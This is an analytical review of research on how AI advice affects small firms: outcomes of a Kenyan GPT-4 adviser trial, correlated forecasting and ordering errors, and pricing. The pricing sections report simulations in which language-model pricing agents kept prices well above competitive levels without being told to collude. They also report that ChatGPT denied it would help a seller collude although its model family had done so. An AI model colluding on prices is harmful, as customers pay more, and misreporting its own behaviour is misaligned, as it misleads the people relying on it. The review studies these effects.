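Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). Their businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

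The researchers gave a random half of the owners a WhatsApp adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They instructed the model to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to Kenyan small businesses. Owners could ask for more detail on any suggestion. The other half received business guides published by the International Labour Organization. Because both groups received help, they should have been about equally inclined to report good results to please the researchers.

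The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over the following two months, and 97% completed every survey. They combined the answers into one index and compared the groups in standard deviations (s.d.). They had also announced in advance that they would look separately at owners who were above and below the median before the experiment began.

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
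|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 s.d. | −0.06 to 0.16 | none detected |
| Above the median beforehand | +0.19 s.d. | −0.02 to 0.38 | up 15% |
| Below the median beforehand | −0.09 s.d. | −0.15 to −0.03 | down nearly 10% |

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Earlier experiments mostly found that AI helped the least skilled people most, but they gave everyone a narrow task, such as writing a memo, whereas a business owner also has to choose the task.

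The 2024 draft of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* concluded that weaker performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version instead attributes the difference to the advice that owners chose to implement. Stronger and weaker performers asked about the same subjects and received similar replies. A program trained to guess from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The average question was about 14 words long, and the adviser had no information about a business beyond what the owner typed.

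Weaker performers tended to act on suggestions that would suit any business. In the control group, 39% of weaker performers mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with the AI adviser. Stronger performers with the adviser more often described changes that fitted their own situation. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

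The adviser's effect on how alike owners' choices were seems to differ between stronger and weaker performers. The researchers did not compare owners' decisions pair by pair, but they counted uncommon words, those used by five or fewer owners to describe their changes. Stronger performers with the adviser used about 20% more of these words than stronger performers without it, while weaker performers, if anything, used fewer. The chance that two randomly chosen weaker performers both mention discounts or advertising is about 15% without the adviser and 26% with it.

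The owners drew on one source, moved in the same direction and lost money, which is the closest thing in the field evidence to a shared error. The finding is tentative because the researchers looked for an explanation after they had seen the results, and their keyword count puts a shop that cut its prices in the same category as one that printed leaflets. The owners were also spread across Kenya and many trades, so the experiment cannot show what happens when neighbouring competitors all cut their prices at once.

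The advice was fairly diverse. The adviser produced 4,207 different suggestions, and the most common one, "Community Engagement", came up only 59 times, though the true variety was smaller because differently worded suggestions can mean the same thing. Weaker performers became more alike mainly because they chose similar suggestions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". The model was GPT-4 and most of the owners were beginners, so the effects could be larger or smaller with current models and more experienced users.

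### Evidence that real ventures became more alike

No published study appears to have measured whether small firms' prices, stock orders or hiring decisions became more alike after their owners started using AI. The closest evidence concerns what new ventures decide to make. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) describes an analysis by Cheng and Gao (2026) of 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where developers and small companies announce new products. After the release of ChatGPT, the share of distinctive launches fell from 25% to 16%, and it fell more sharply in categories where AI could more easily help people come up with ideas.

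That last pattern suggests AI advice played a part. But ChatGPT also changed what customers wanted and what developers could build. Thousands of founders might have launched chatbots in 2023 because chatbots were selling, without asking a model for ideas.

Lu and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and Lee (2024), who tracked more than four million digital artworks by over 50,000 users. After artists adopted image generators, their works became more similar on average in subject and style. Following the same artists before and after adoption makes it easier to separate the tool's effect from wider trends. A small business owner choosing a product range faces something like the artist's decision, but an owner setting a price can also consider costs and competitors' prices, which may bring the decision back towards what suits the shop.

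### Larger firms in China

By contrast, *Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that larger Chinese companies that adopted generative AI imitated their peers' investment decisions less. The effect was stronger in high-tech industries and in companies not owned by the state. Wang, Wu and Zhang suggest that uncertainty leads managers to copy competitors. A manager who cannot tell whether demand will grow learns something from a competitor's new factory, because the competitor presumably expects to fill it. If AI helps the manager form a clear view earlier, there is less reason to wait and copy.

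*Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior* links AI use to less herding, but it gives neither the size of the effect nor the measure of herding behind it. Economists can measure herding by how far a company's investment lies from its industry's average or by how strongly the company responds to what its peers did earlier. Companies that followed the same model would cluster around the average, so the first measure would count them as herding even if none had looked at the others. The second measure could miss their agreement. The result therefore does not show that companies using AI stopped making the same mistakes.

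Better-run companies may also adopt AI first. A company with a capable planning department is likely to try new software early and trust its own forecasts, so its decisions would look independent even if the software had no effect. Wang, Wu and Zhang acknowledge that management quality could affect both adoption and investment, and that omitting it could make the effect look too large or too small. Small firms pose a further difficulty because few have anyone whose job is to question the model's analysis before the owner acts on it.

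A second Chinese study reports that heavy AI use makes companies more alike. *The Inverted-U Relationship Between AI and Corporate Innovation Performance* (2026) covers 2,847 listed manufacturers from 2010 to 2023. It measures a company's AI use by counting AI-related terms in its annual report. If the count is N, the measure is W = ln(N + 1), and the estimated effect on the logarithm of invention patent applications is

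0.153W − 0.026W².

This curve rises and then falls, which is the inverted U of the title. It peaks at W = 0.153/(2 × 0.026), or about 2.9, which corresponds to roughly 18 AI terms in an annual report. The count was zero in at least half of the observations, so most companies were far below the peak. The evidence that the curve falls after the peak is also weak, because the squared term is significant only at the 10% level.

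The study attributes the decline to companies relying on the same standardised AI solutions, citing an average text similarity of 0.324 among companies with high AI use and 0.187 among those with low use. It presents this as similarity between patents, but the method it describes compares word frequencies in annual reports. Companies that write a lot about AI share that vocabulary, so their reports would look more alike even if their inventions had nothing in common. The comparison is also between two groups and does not track individual companies as they adopt AI. Most of the period predates ChatGPT, and the terms the researchers started from included "cloud computing" and "Internet of Things".

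### Less copying and more common error

A shop can copy its neighbours less and still share more of its mistakes with other shops, because its owner uses the model's advice instead. Suppose 1,000 shops are spread evenly over 50 towns, and each owner's order is a weighted average of up to three estimates. The owner's own estimate is typically off by 10%, independently of everyone else's. The estimate an owner gets from watching other shops in town is also typically off by 10%, and all 20 shops in the town share that error. The model's estimate is off by 8%, and for simplicity all 1,000 shops share that error.

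Before AI, owners put 70% of the weight on their own estimate and 30% on the neighbours. With AI, they put 50% on their own estimate, 10% on the neighbours and 40% on the model.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the neighbours | 30% | 10% |
| Typical error of one shop | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Typical error of the average order in one town | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Typical error of the average order across all 50 towns | 0.5% | 3.2% |

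With the model's advice, every shop makes better decisions, and a study of imitation would correctly find that owners copy each other much less. The error averaged over the shops in one town hardly changes, but the error averaged over all 50 towns grows more than sixfold. Local fashions used to differ from town to town and largely cancelled out, while the model makes the same error everywhere. A local wholesaler would notice no difference, but a manufacturer that supplies the whole country would see its orders swing.

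By giving weight to their own estimates, owners bring private information into the decision, such as a road closure planned for November or a regular customer who is moving away. They can do this by describing the situation to the model or by adjusting its answer. A 14-word question can include little of this information, and in the strategy experiments described earlier, even detailed company descriptions only modestly reduced the models' shared preferences. Owners therefore have to rely largely on their own judgement to adjust the answer, and in Kenya those whose businesses were already weak seem to have been the least able to do so.

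The example assumes that every shop uses the same model. If only some do, the common part of the average error is roughly the share of shops using the model, times the weight they give it, times the model's typical error. This comes to about 0.3% if the share is the 8% of firms that use AI for strategy in the Census data, and about 0.7% if it is the 23% that use it for planning or analysis in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey. Both figures are similar in size to the 0.5% that the shops produced without AI. If nearly every owner in a trade consulted the same assistant, the common part would approach the full 3.2%.

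## Pricing with shared models

Two bakeries that pay the same for flour and rent will charge about the same for a loaf, whether or not their owners ask the same model. Similar prices do harm when customers pay more than they would if the sellers were competing. Shared software can lead to such prices in three ways. Sellers may rely on the same forecast of what customers will pay, and so misjudge the same customers. Pricing programs may keep prices up by reacting to one another's price cuts, without any agreement among the sellers. Or competitors may send private data to one company, whose tool recommends a price to each of them. An owner who occasionally consults a chatbot relies on the same forecast as other owners, but usually doesn't change prices often enough for the second way or pool data with competitors as the third requires.

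### A shared forecast

Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, model two firms that sell the same product and choose, for each customer, between a regular price and a discount. An online shop makes this choice when it emails coupons to some of its visitors. For example, suppose the regular price is $30, the discounted price is $10, and the product costs nothing to make. Three quarters of customers would pay $30 if they had to. The rest would pay $10 but not $30.

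Neither firm can see which kind of customer it is serving. Each has an algorithm that guesses, and the guess is right equally often for both kinds. A firm charges $30 if its algorithm predicts that the customer would pay that much, and $10 otherwise. The firms' earnings from a customer depend on both prices.

| Prices offered | Customer would pay $30 | Customer would pay only $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both $30 | $15 each | nothing |
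| One $30, one $10 | $3 for the dearer firm, $9 for the cheaper | $10 for the cheaper firm |
| Both $10 | $5 each | $5 each |

These are average earnings, because customers who see two equal prices pick a firm at random. When the prices differ, most customers who would pay $30 take the cheaper offer, but one in ten buys at $30 without comparing. Jo and colleagues call this share σ. It runs from 0, when everyone compares, to 0.5, when customers ignore price differences.

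If the firms use separate algorithms that err independently, one firm will often offer a discount that the other withholds, and the customer can take it. If both use the same algorithm, they make the same guess about every customer, so a customer who gets a high price from one firm also gets it from the other. The next table shows the consequences in three cases.

| Forecasts | Average profit per customer, each firm | Customers able to pay $30 who see at least one $10 offer | Other customers who see no price they can afford |
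|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, right 60% of the time | $7.86 | 64% | 16% |
| Shared, right 60% of the time | $9.00 | 40% | 40% |
| Separate, right 70% of the time | $8.88 | 51% | 9% |

Sharing a forecast raises each firm's profit by $1.14 per customer, even though neither firm's predictions are more accurate. Fewer customers see a discount, and the share of poorer customers who go without rises from 16% to 40%. Jo and colleagues prove that higher correlation always hurts consumers, as long as both firms still find it worthwhile to follow their algorithms.

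The firms do not always gain. Sharing a forecast turns cases in which the two prices differ into cases in which they match, and half of those matches are at $30 and half at $10. Among customers who would pay $30, the firms together earn an average of $20 when prices match and $12 when they differ. Among the others, they earn an average of $5 when prices match and $10 when they differ, because two matching high prices lose the sale. If a sale at the regular price earns H, a discounted sale earns L, and a share θ of customers would pay the regular price, both firms prefer correlated forecasts when

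θ(H − L)(1 − 2σ) > (1 − θ)L.

In the example, this is 12 > 2.5. The left side grows as σ falls, so firms gain most from correlation when their customers compare prices carefully. Those customers would also have gained most from competition.

The last row of the table shows why a firm might accept a worse forecast. Two firms with separate algorithms that are right 70% of the time earn $8.88 per customer, but they would earn $9.00 if both used a shared algorithm that is right only 60% of the time. Separate algorithms would have to be about 71% accurate to match that, though Jo and colleagues give 72% for the same case. Neither firm would want to switch first, since it would earn only $8.45 until its rival followed. But once both share the forecast, a firm that went back to its own better algorithm would earn only $8.25. Both situations are therefore stable, and the shared one is better for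 the firms and worse for their customers. In some conditions, two firms would even follow a shared algorithm that is no more accurate than a coin toss, because it still lets each firm know what the other will charge.

Jo and colleagues tested the idea on American census records, with two firms that had to predict which people earned more than $50,000. Each firm chose between a random forest, tuned to be more accurate, and logistic regression, a simpler method whose mistakes vary less from one firm to the next. When the regular price was far above the discounted price and customers compared prices, both firms earned more with the simpler method. In a second test, one firm had data from Texas and the other from Florida, and either could replace some of it with Californian data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. When a regular sale earned six times as much as a discounted one, one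 firm settled on 90% Californian data and the other on 70%. When it earned ten times as much, both used only Californian data. The incentive can therefore appear with real data, though the prices and the customers' behavior were invented.

Sharing an algorithm is less stable with more sellers. When Jo and colleagues extended the model to four or five firms, sharing was stable over any sizeable range only if the algorithm was right 90% of the time and a regular sale earned at least five times as much as a discounted one. A weaker algorithm misjudges customers more often, and each mistake lets a firm outside the group undercut the firms that share it. Customer loyalty also weakens the incentive to share, because the less popular firm needs to be able to undercut the favorite.

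The strategic part of this argument does not suit small shops well, because it assumes that each firm knows how accurate both algorithms are and how closely their errors are correlated. A shop owner rarely knows which model a nearby competitor uses. But an owner who picks a popular assistant for convenience still ends up with correlated errors, and customers lose from matching prices whether or not the firms intended to match.

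Most small shops also post one price for everybody. Correlated pricing errors can still cost their customers money, because people who compare prices pay the lowest one they find. Suppose four shops' prices are each typically 5% away from the right price, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the cheapest of the four will on average be about 5% below the right price. At a correlation of 0.3, it will be about 4.3% below. If all four shops make the same error, they charge the same price, which on average is the right one, so shoppers who compare prices lose the whole 5% saving. This happens even if the forecast has no upward bias. The example assumes that customers check all four shops and that no owner reacts to a cheaper neighbour.

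### Models that keep prices up

The second kind of research examines how sellers react to each other. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Economists explain this by the fear of retaliation. A shop that cuts its price wins customers for a while, but it may decide against the cut if it expects its rivals to cut theirs in response.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market in which this choice is easy to see. Four sellers each offer one product that costs 1.00 to make, and all set their prices at the same time in every round. The sales of seller i, who charges pᵢ, are

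qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)],

where the sum runs over all four sellers and the 1 stands for the choice to buy nothing. If each seller charges the price that is best for it given the others' prices, all four charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 per round. One owner of all four products would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 on each. Starting from 2.05, a seller who drops to 1.50 alone earns 0.34 and pushes its rivals down to 0.08. Everyone is therefore tempted to cut, and if everyone does, everyone ends up back near 0.08.

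Researchers summarise the outcome with the collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is the sellers' profit above the competitive level, divided by the monopoly rent, which is the extra profit a monopoly brings. It is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist. An average profit of 0.14 in Lee's market gives an index of about 0.5, so the sellers have captured about half of the monopoly rent.

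Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two simple programs learned to price by trial and error over a very long training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used the same kind of market but replaced those programs with language models, which can set sensible prices without such training. In each of 42 runs, two copies of GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds. Before each round, each model received its costs, an upper limit on what customers would pay, the prices, sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being software.

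The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected those prices considerably. One version repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the profitability version led to higher ones, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. When the two sellers used different versions, prices were still above the competitive level, and the seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival.

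To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulation from particular rounds, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. This raised prices by about 5% of the monopolist's markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Losing its other notes may explain part of each change, but the opposite effects suggest that the content of the sentences mattered. In February 2026 they repeated the main test on GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, using the instructions about profitability. The average profit implies a collusion index of about 0.43.

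Fish and colleagues gave both sellers the same model in these tests. Lee looks at the ordinary case of two competing hardware shops whose assistants run on models from different companies. He used small, cheap models from four companies, with reasoning at the lowest setting, and ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination. The table covers the last 50 rounds, and a market counts as settled if prices hardly changed during them.

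| Sellers | Collusion index Δ | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
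| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Identical Claude sellers captured 79% of the monopoly rent, identical Gemini sellers 72% and identical DeepSeek sellers 24%. Identical GPT sellers captured none of it, although they were not competing. In 14 of their 20 markets, the price drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. Their index is negative because these prices hurt the sellers as well as their customers.

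Sharing a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices. The average index was 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across markets with a single model, a difference that chance could easily produce. Which models were in the market mattered more. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, the highest opening price of any model, and lowered their prices for about 30 rounds as rivals undercut them. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers mostly stopped reacting, so prices stayed where they were, which was usually high in markets with Gemini. DeepSeek sellers undercut one another heavily when they had only each other as rivals, but they reached an index of 0.87 when they faced two Gemini sellers.

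The market with one seller of each kind came close to the competitive outcome. This is the study's best evidence that variety helps customers, but the effect is only borderline statistically significant after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. The effects for the other mixtures are not significant after that correction.

Lee found that in markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent gap shifted about a quarter of the monopoly rent to the DeepSeek sellers, because the Gemini sellers seldom responded to a price cut once the market had settled. A shop owner whose assistant recommends the highest price in the area may therefore be raising competitors' profits more than their own.

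*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of market, in which two sellers each decide how much to produce of two goods. Prices fall as total output rises, and costs can differ between the sellers. Collusion here means dividing the market, with each seller concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers scored each run for collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the sellers' specialisation and each market's concentration with the competitive outcome. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. Without any rules, the average score was 3.1 and half of the runs showed severe collusion. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the identical ones, which fits his own finding that competing against a model from a different vendor does not reliably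 lower prices.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written ban on collusion in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. When they added software that watched the market for signs of collusion and fined offenders between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. If written bans generally work this badly, an owner cannot do much by telling an assistant to price fairly. Asking the assistant whether it would collude is no better. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not, although the same family of models had done so in their experiment.

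The simulations leave out much of what real shops face, including new rivals and customer complaints. Cheap models with little reasoning may also behave differently from the models most owners use. GPT-5 Nano, the model behind Lee's GPT sellers, never settled on a price in a market of its own. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, from the same company, with two sellers, it kept prices about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The model's version and the number of sellers may both matter, so the table's ranking of vendors is not a sound basis for choosing an assistant.

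### Petrol stations and apartments

Petrol stations come closest to a real test of pricing programs that react to each other. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German stations, which began to adopt pricing software in large numbers around 2017. No public list shows which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. In Lee's summary of their main result for local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

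That pattern is hard to explain by better forecasting alone. If the software only helped a station judge demand, a station that adopted it should have gained even when its rival did not adopt it. The programs may have learned to avoid undercutting each other, or two stations using the same vendor's method may have arrived at the same price, as in Jo and colleagues' model. Margins alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Areas where both stations adopted the software may also have differed from other areas in ways that affected margins.

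Pricing software may raise prices even when only some sellers use it. Lee cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who find that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them. A slow seller has less reason to cut its price because it knows the fast one will match the cut almost at once. A small shop that competes with a large online retailer could be the slow seller even if it uses no pricing software.

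Some competing landlords set rents with the same company's software. Calder-Wang and Kim (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared American apartment buildings that used pricing software with others in the same markets between 2005 and 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts, as they would with good forecasts. But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, even in buildings that did not use it. Landlords can raise their own rents when they see neighbouring rents go up. A vendor may also find most of its customers in places where rents are rising anyway, so the link between software use and higher rents is weaker evidence of coordination than the result from the petrol stations.

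The rental market differs from the others because its pricing software could draw on private information from competing landlords, the practice behind the RealPage litigation. Jo and colleagues describe such arrangements as a hub and spokes, in which firms send their information to a central company, receive recommended prices, and may come under pressure if they deviate from them. The central company already has the competitors' data, whereas a seller in Lee's market had to infer its rivals' plans from their prices.

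A general chatbot normally answers from its training and whatever the owner supplies, and nobody checks whether the owner follows the advice. But vendors could let confidential information pass between firms in two ways. An assistant that a platform offers to all its sellers could base one shop's price on its competitors' confidential sales. A vendor that trains on its users' conversations might also let one owner's plans influence the advice another receives. Fish and colleagues kept their models' queries out of training to exclude this second possibility, and left open how serious it might be.

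### An owner who asks once a month

A gift shop owner who asks a chatbot each month what to charge for candles could in principle take part in tacit collusion, even though monthly pricing looks too slow to do harm. In Lee's market, a seller who undercuts three rivals charging the monopoly price earns at most about 0.15 extra per round. If the rivals then drop to the competitive price, the seller loses about 0.12 per round for as long as they stay there, so two months of low prices would cancel out the gain from one month of undercutting. An owner who expects the other shops to follow within a month therefore has a reason to leave prices alone, whether or not the shops use a model.

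Reaching that understanding through a chatbot would take much longer. Identical Claude sellers settled on a price after 10 to 15 rounds, which would take about a year if the shop asked once a month. Gemini sellers kept adjusting for about 30 rounds, or two and a half years. Over that time the shop's costs would change, new competitors might open, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times.

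The owner also gives the chatbot much less information than the models in these experiments had, which received everybody's recent prices and their own notes in every round. When Fish and colleagues deleted the notes in a simpler test with a single seller, the model found the most profitable price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 with notes. Questions as short as the Kenyan owners' can't include a price history. Without one, a model can't know that a rival cut its price in response to an earlier change, so it can't base its advice on the threat of retaliation. Assistants with a memory, or with access to a shop's sales records, would have some of the missing information.

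For one-off advice, a model's opening price is a better guide than its prices after 200 rounds. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in 220 cases each. Both prices are well above the monopoly price of 2.05. If four owners adopted Claude's opening price and never changed it, the collusion index would be about 0.42, although no seller had reacted to any other. If they all adopted Gemini's, customers would buy so little that each shop would earn less than half of the competitive profit. These high prices would be a shared pricing error, and rules against retaliation or agreement would not cover them.

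This result may not apply well to a real shop. Lee told the models only the cost, the number of sellers and that prices had to be between 0 and 5, and 2.50 is the middle of that range. With so little information, the models may simply have picked a round number. An owner who mentions that the shop next door charges $12 gives the model a much better starting point, but one who mentions only the cost of the candle is closer to Lee's experiment and may well get the same markup as other owners who do the same.

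AI advice could raise or lower prices. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that a model will recommend a lower price to an owner who asks how to sell more than to one who asks how to protect profits. The weaker Kenyan businesses turned to discounts and advertising, which also suggests lower prices. But a model that warns against price wars could raise them. Fish and colleagues cite Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while weaker ones undercut their competitors, started more price wars and earned less. If a chatbot taught weaker managers to price like stronger ones, their shops would earn more and their customers would pay more.

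Few pairs of neighbouring shops are likely to be taking AI advice now. If between 8% and 23% of small firms use AI for planning, analysis or strategy, and neighbours adopt it independently of each other, both shops would be using it in only 0.6% to 5% of pairs. The true share could be higher where owners in the same trade recommend tools to each other. In the German petrol market, margins did not rise when only one of two competing stations adopted pricing software.

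The situation changes if the owner lets software set the prices. Repricing tools for online marketplaces already do this within a minimum and maximum chosen by the seller, and Fish and colleagues mention that competing sellers could end up with identical instructions by using ready-made pricing chatbots. An assistant that checked competitors' prices and adjusted the shop's own every hour would get through 30 rounds in little more than a day, even if the owner opened the chatbot only once a month to ask about sales.

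## Stock orders and contingency plans

A shop owner can change a poor price the next morning, but one who orders holiday toys in August usually gets only one chance, because the factory can't make more in time and few people want the leftovers in January. Economists call this ordering problem the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come.

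Suppose a shop sells an item for $10, pays $4 for it and can't sell leftovers at any price. Ordering one more unit always costs $4, and it earns $10 only if demand is high enough to sell that unit. The extra unit is therefore worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 4/10. That chance falls as the order grows, so the best order q is the one at which the chance of selling out has fallen to 40%:

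P(demand > q) = cost / price = 4/10.

If demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, it has a 40% chance of exceeding 100 + 0.253 × 20 units, so the shop should order about 105. The best order depends heavily on the margin. It would be about 126 if the item cost $1 and about 83 if it cost $8.

The rule needs a demand forecast, which is usually the part an owner gets from a model. Suppose each owner's estimate of average demand is typically off by 10 units. If the owner applies the rule correctly, the order is off by the same 10 units. Ordering 115 or 95 units instead of 105 lowers the shop's expected profit from about $523 to about $513, which an owner would hardly notice amid normal swings in demand. As with the holiday orders at the start, the error in the total depends on how correlated the shops' errors are. Together, 1,000 such shops should order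 about 105,000 units. Their total is typically off by about 316 units if the errors are independent and by 10,000 if they are fully shared.

Each shop loses about $10 on average whether or not ordering errors are correlated across shops. The extra harm from correlation falls on customers and suppliers. If every shop orders 10 units too few in the same season, the chance of selling out rises from 40% to 60% at all of them at once.

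### What suppliers see

A wholesaler who receives orders for 115,000 units instead of 105,000 has to decide whether customers want more. If the shops' errors were independent, a jump of 10,000 units would be more than thirty times the typical error in the total, and the wholesaler could treat it as a real rise in demand. But if the shops all use a forecast from the same AI model, the jump may come from a single mistake by that model.

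A shared ordering error can grow as it moves up the supply chain. Suppose customers buy 100,000 candles every month. One month the error leads shops to order 10,000 too many, and because candles keep, the shops use up the surplus by ordering 10,000 fewer than usual the next month. The wholesaler aims to hold one month's orders in stock, so it adjusts its stock whenever the shops' orders change.

| | Normal month | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
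|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Shops order | 100,000 | 110,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Wholesaler orders from the factory | 100,000 | 120,000 | 70,000 | 110,000 |

The shops' orders move by 20,000 units between the first two months, and the factory's by 50,000, although customers never changed their behaviour. Operations researchers call this growth in swings along a supply chain the bullwhip effect. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test of AI agents that run companies in a disrupted supply chain, notes that human players reliably produce it in laboratory games. Independent mistakes by the shops would grow in the same way, but from about 316 units instead of 10,000.

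Forecasting is only one cause of the bullwhip effect. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) summarizes earlier research that also attributes it to batched orders, rationing and changing prices. Shared advice could contribute to the effect through these causes too. For example, the AI tools that told retailers to buy early because of possible tariffs may have led shops to bunch their orders ahead of the same expected price rise.

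### Whether models misjudge stock in the same direction

Researchers have often given language models the newsvendor problem, partly because people make a predictable mistake on it. They order too few high-margin goods and too many low-margin ones, apparently because they start from average demand and adjust too little.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, a small open model. The item sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9. They told the models how demand was distributed between 1 and 300 units, and each model placed 15 orders in a row, learning the actual demand and its profit after each one. The table shows the average orders. The human figures come from an experiment published in 2000, which covered only the first kind of demand.

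| Demand and margin | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quantities equally likely, high margin | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 | 177 |
| All quantities equally likely, low margin | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 | 134 |
| Bell curve, high margin | 184 | 181 | 170 | 154 | – |
| Bell curve, low margin | 117 | 176 | 158 | 154 | – |
| Skewed, with a few very high values, high margin | 165 | 168 | 166 | 145 | – |
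| Skewed, with a few very high values, low margin | 135 | 164 | 139 | 147 | – |

All three models ordered too many low-margin goods under every kind of demand, and too few high-margin goods in every case except the skewed one, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost exactly right. The orders stayed near 150, the middle of the range. If 1,000 owners followed GPT-4 in the second row, they would together order about 100,000 units too many, compared with about 59,000 if they behaved like the people in the experiment. People already share this error, and GPT-4's advice would make it two thirds larger in this case and slightly smaller in the first row.

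Liu and colleagues found that the bias remained when they gave the models the formula for the best order. The models also chased demand more than people do, raising an order after a high-demand round and lowering it after a low one, although each round's demand was independent of the last. For a single shop, chasing demand adds noise to its orders. If the weather gave many shops a busy December, it could also lead their assistants to make the same error by all raising the next order.

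*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, on tasks from nine experiments in operations management. Nine of the models reproduced both halves of the human pattern in the newsvendor task, but the models' orders varied far less than people's. In the high-margin version, people's orders spread over a wide range, while those of the four strong models the researchers plotted fell on a few values. This lack of spread accounted for more than 70% of the gap between LLaMA-70B's orders and people's.

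A third experiment found similar clustering but much less error. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, gave GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet 30 rounds of the newsvendor problem. They ran each model as 40 simulated people with different ages, backgrounds and fields of study. The models' orders clustered tightly around the best quantity, while human participants' orders varied widely between people and between rounds. GPT-4o had missed by dozens of units in Liu and colleagues' main test but came close to the optimum here. The instructions differed, with Feng and colleagues including worked examples of the profit calculation, so how an owner describes the problem may affect the result as much as the choice of model.

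Clustering around the right answer is a benefit. The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and current ones should have little trouble with the formula once they know the distribution of demand. But no shop owner knows that distribution. The 10,000-unit error in the opening example comes from forecasting demand, whereas in the newsvendor tests the model is given the distribution.

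One of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' set does involve forecasting. A forecaster sees past demand and predicts the next day's, and the test measures what share α of the latest surprise goes into the new forecast:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual demand − old forecast).

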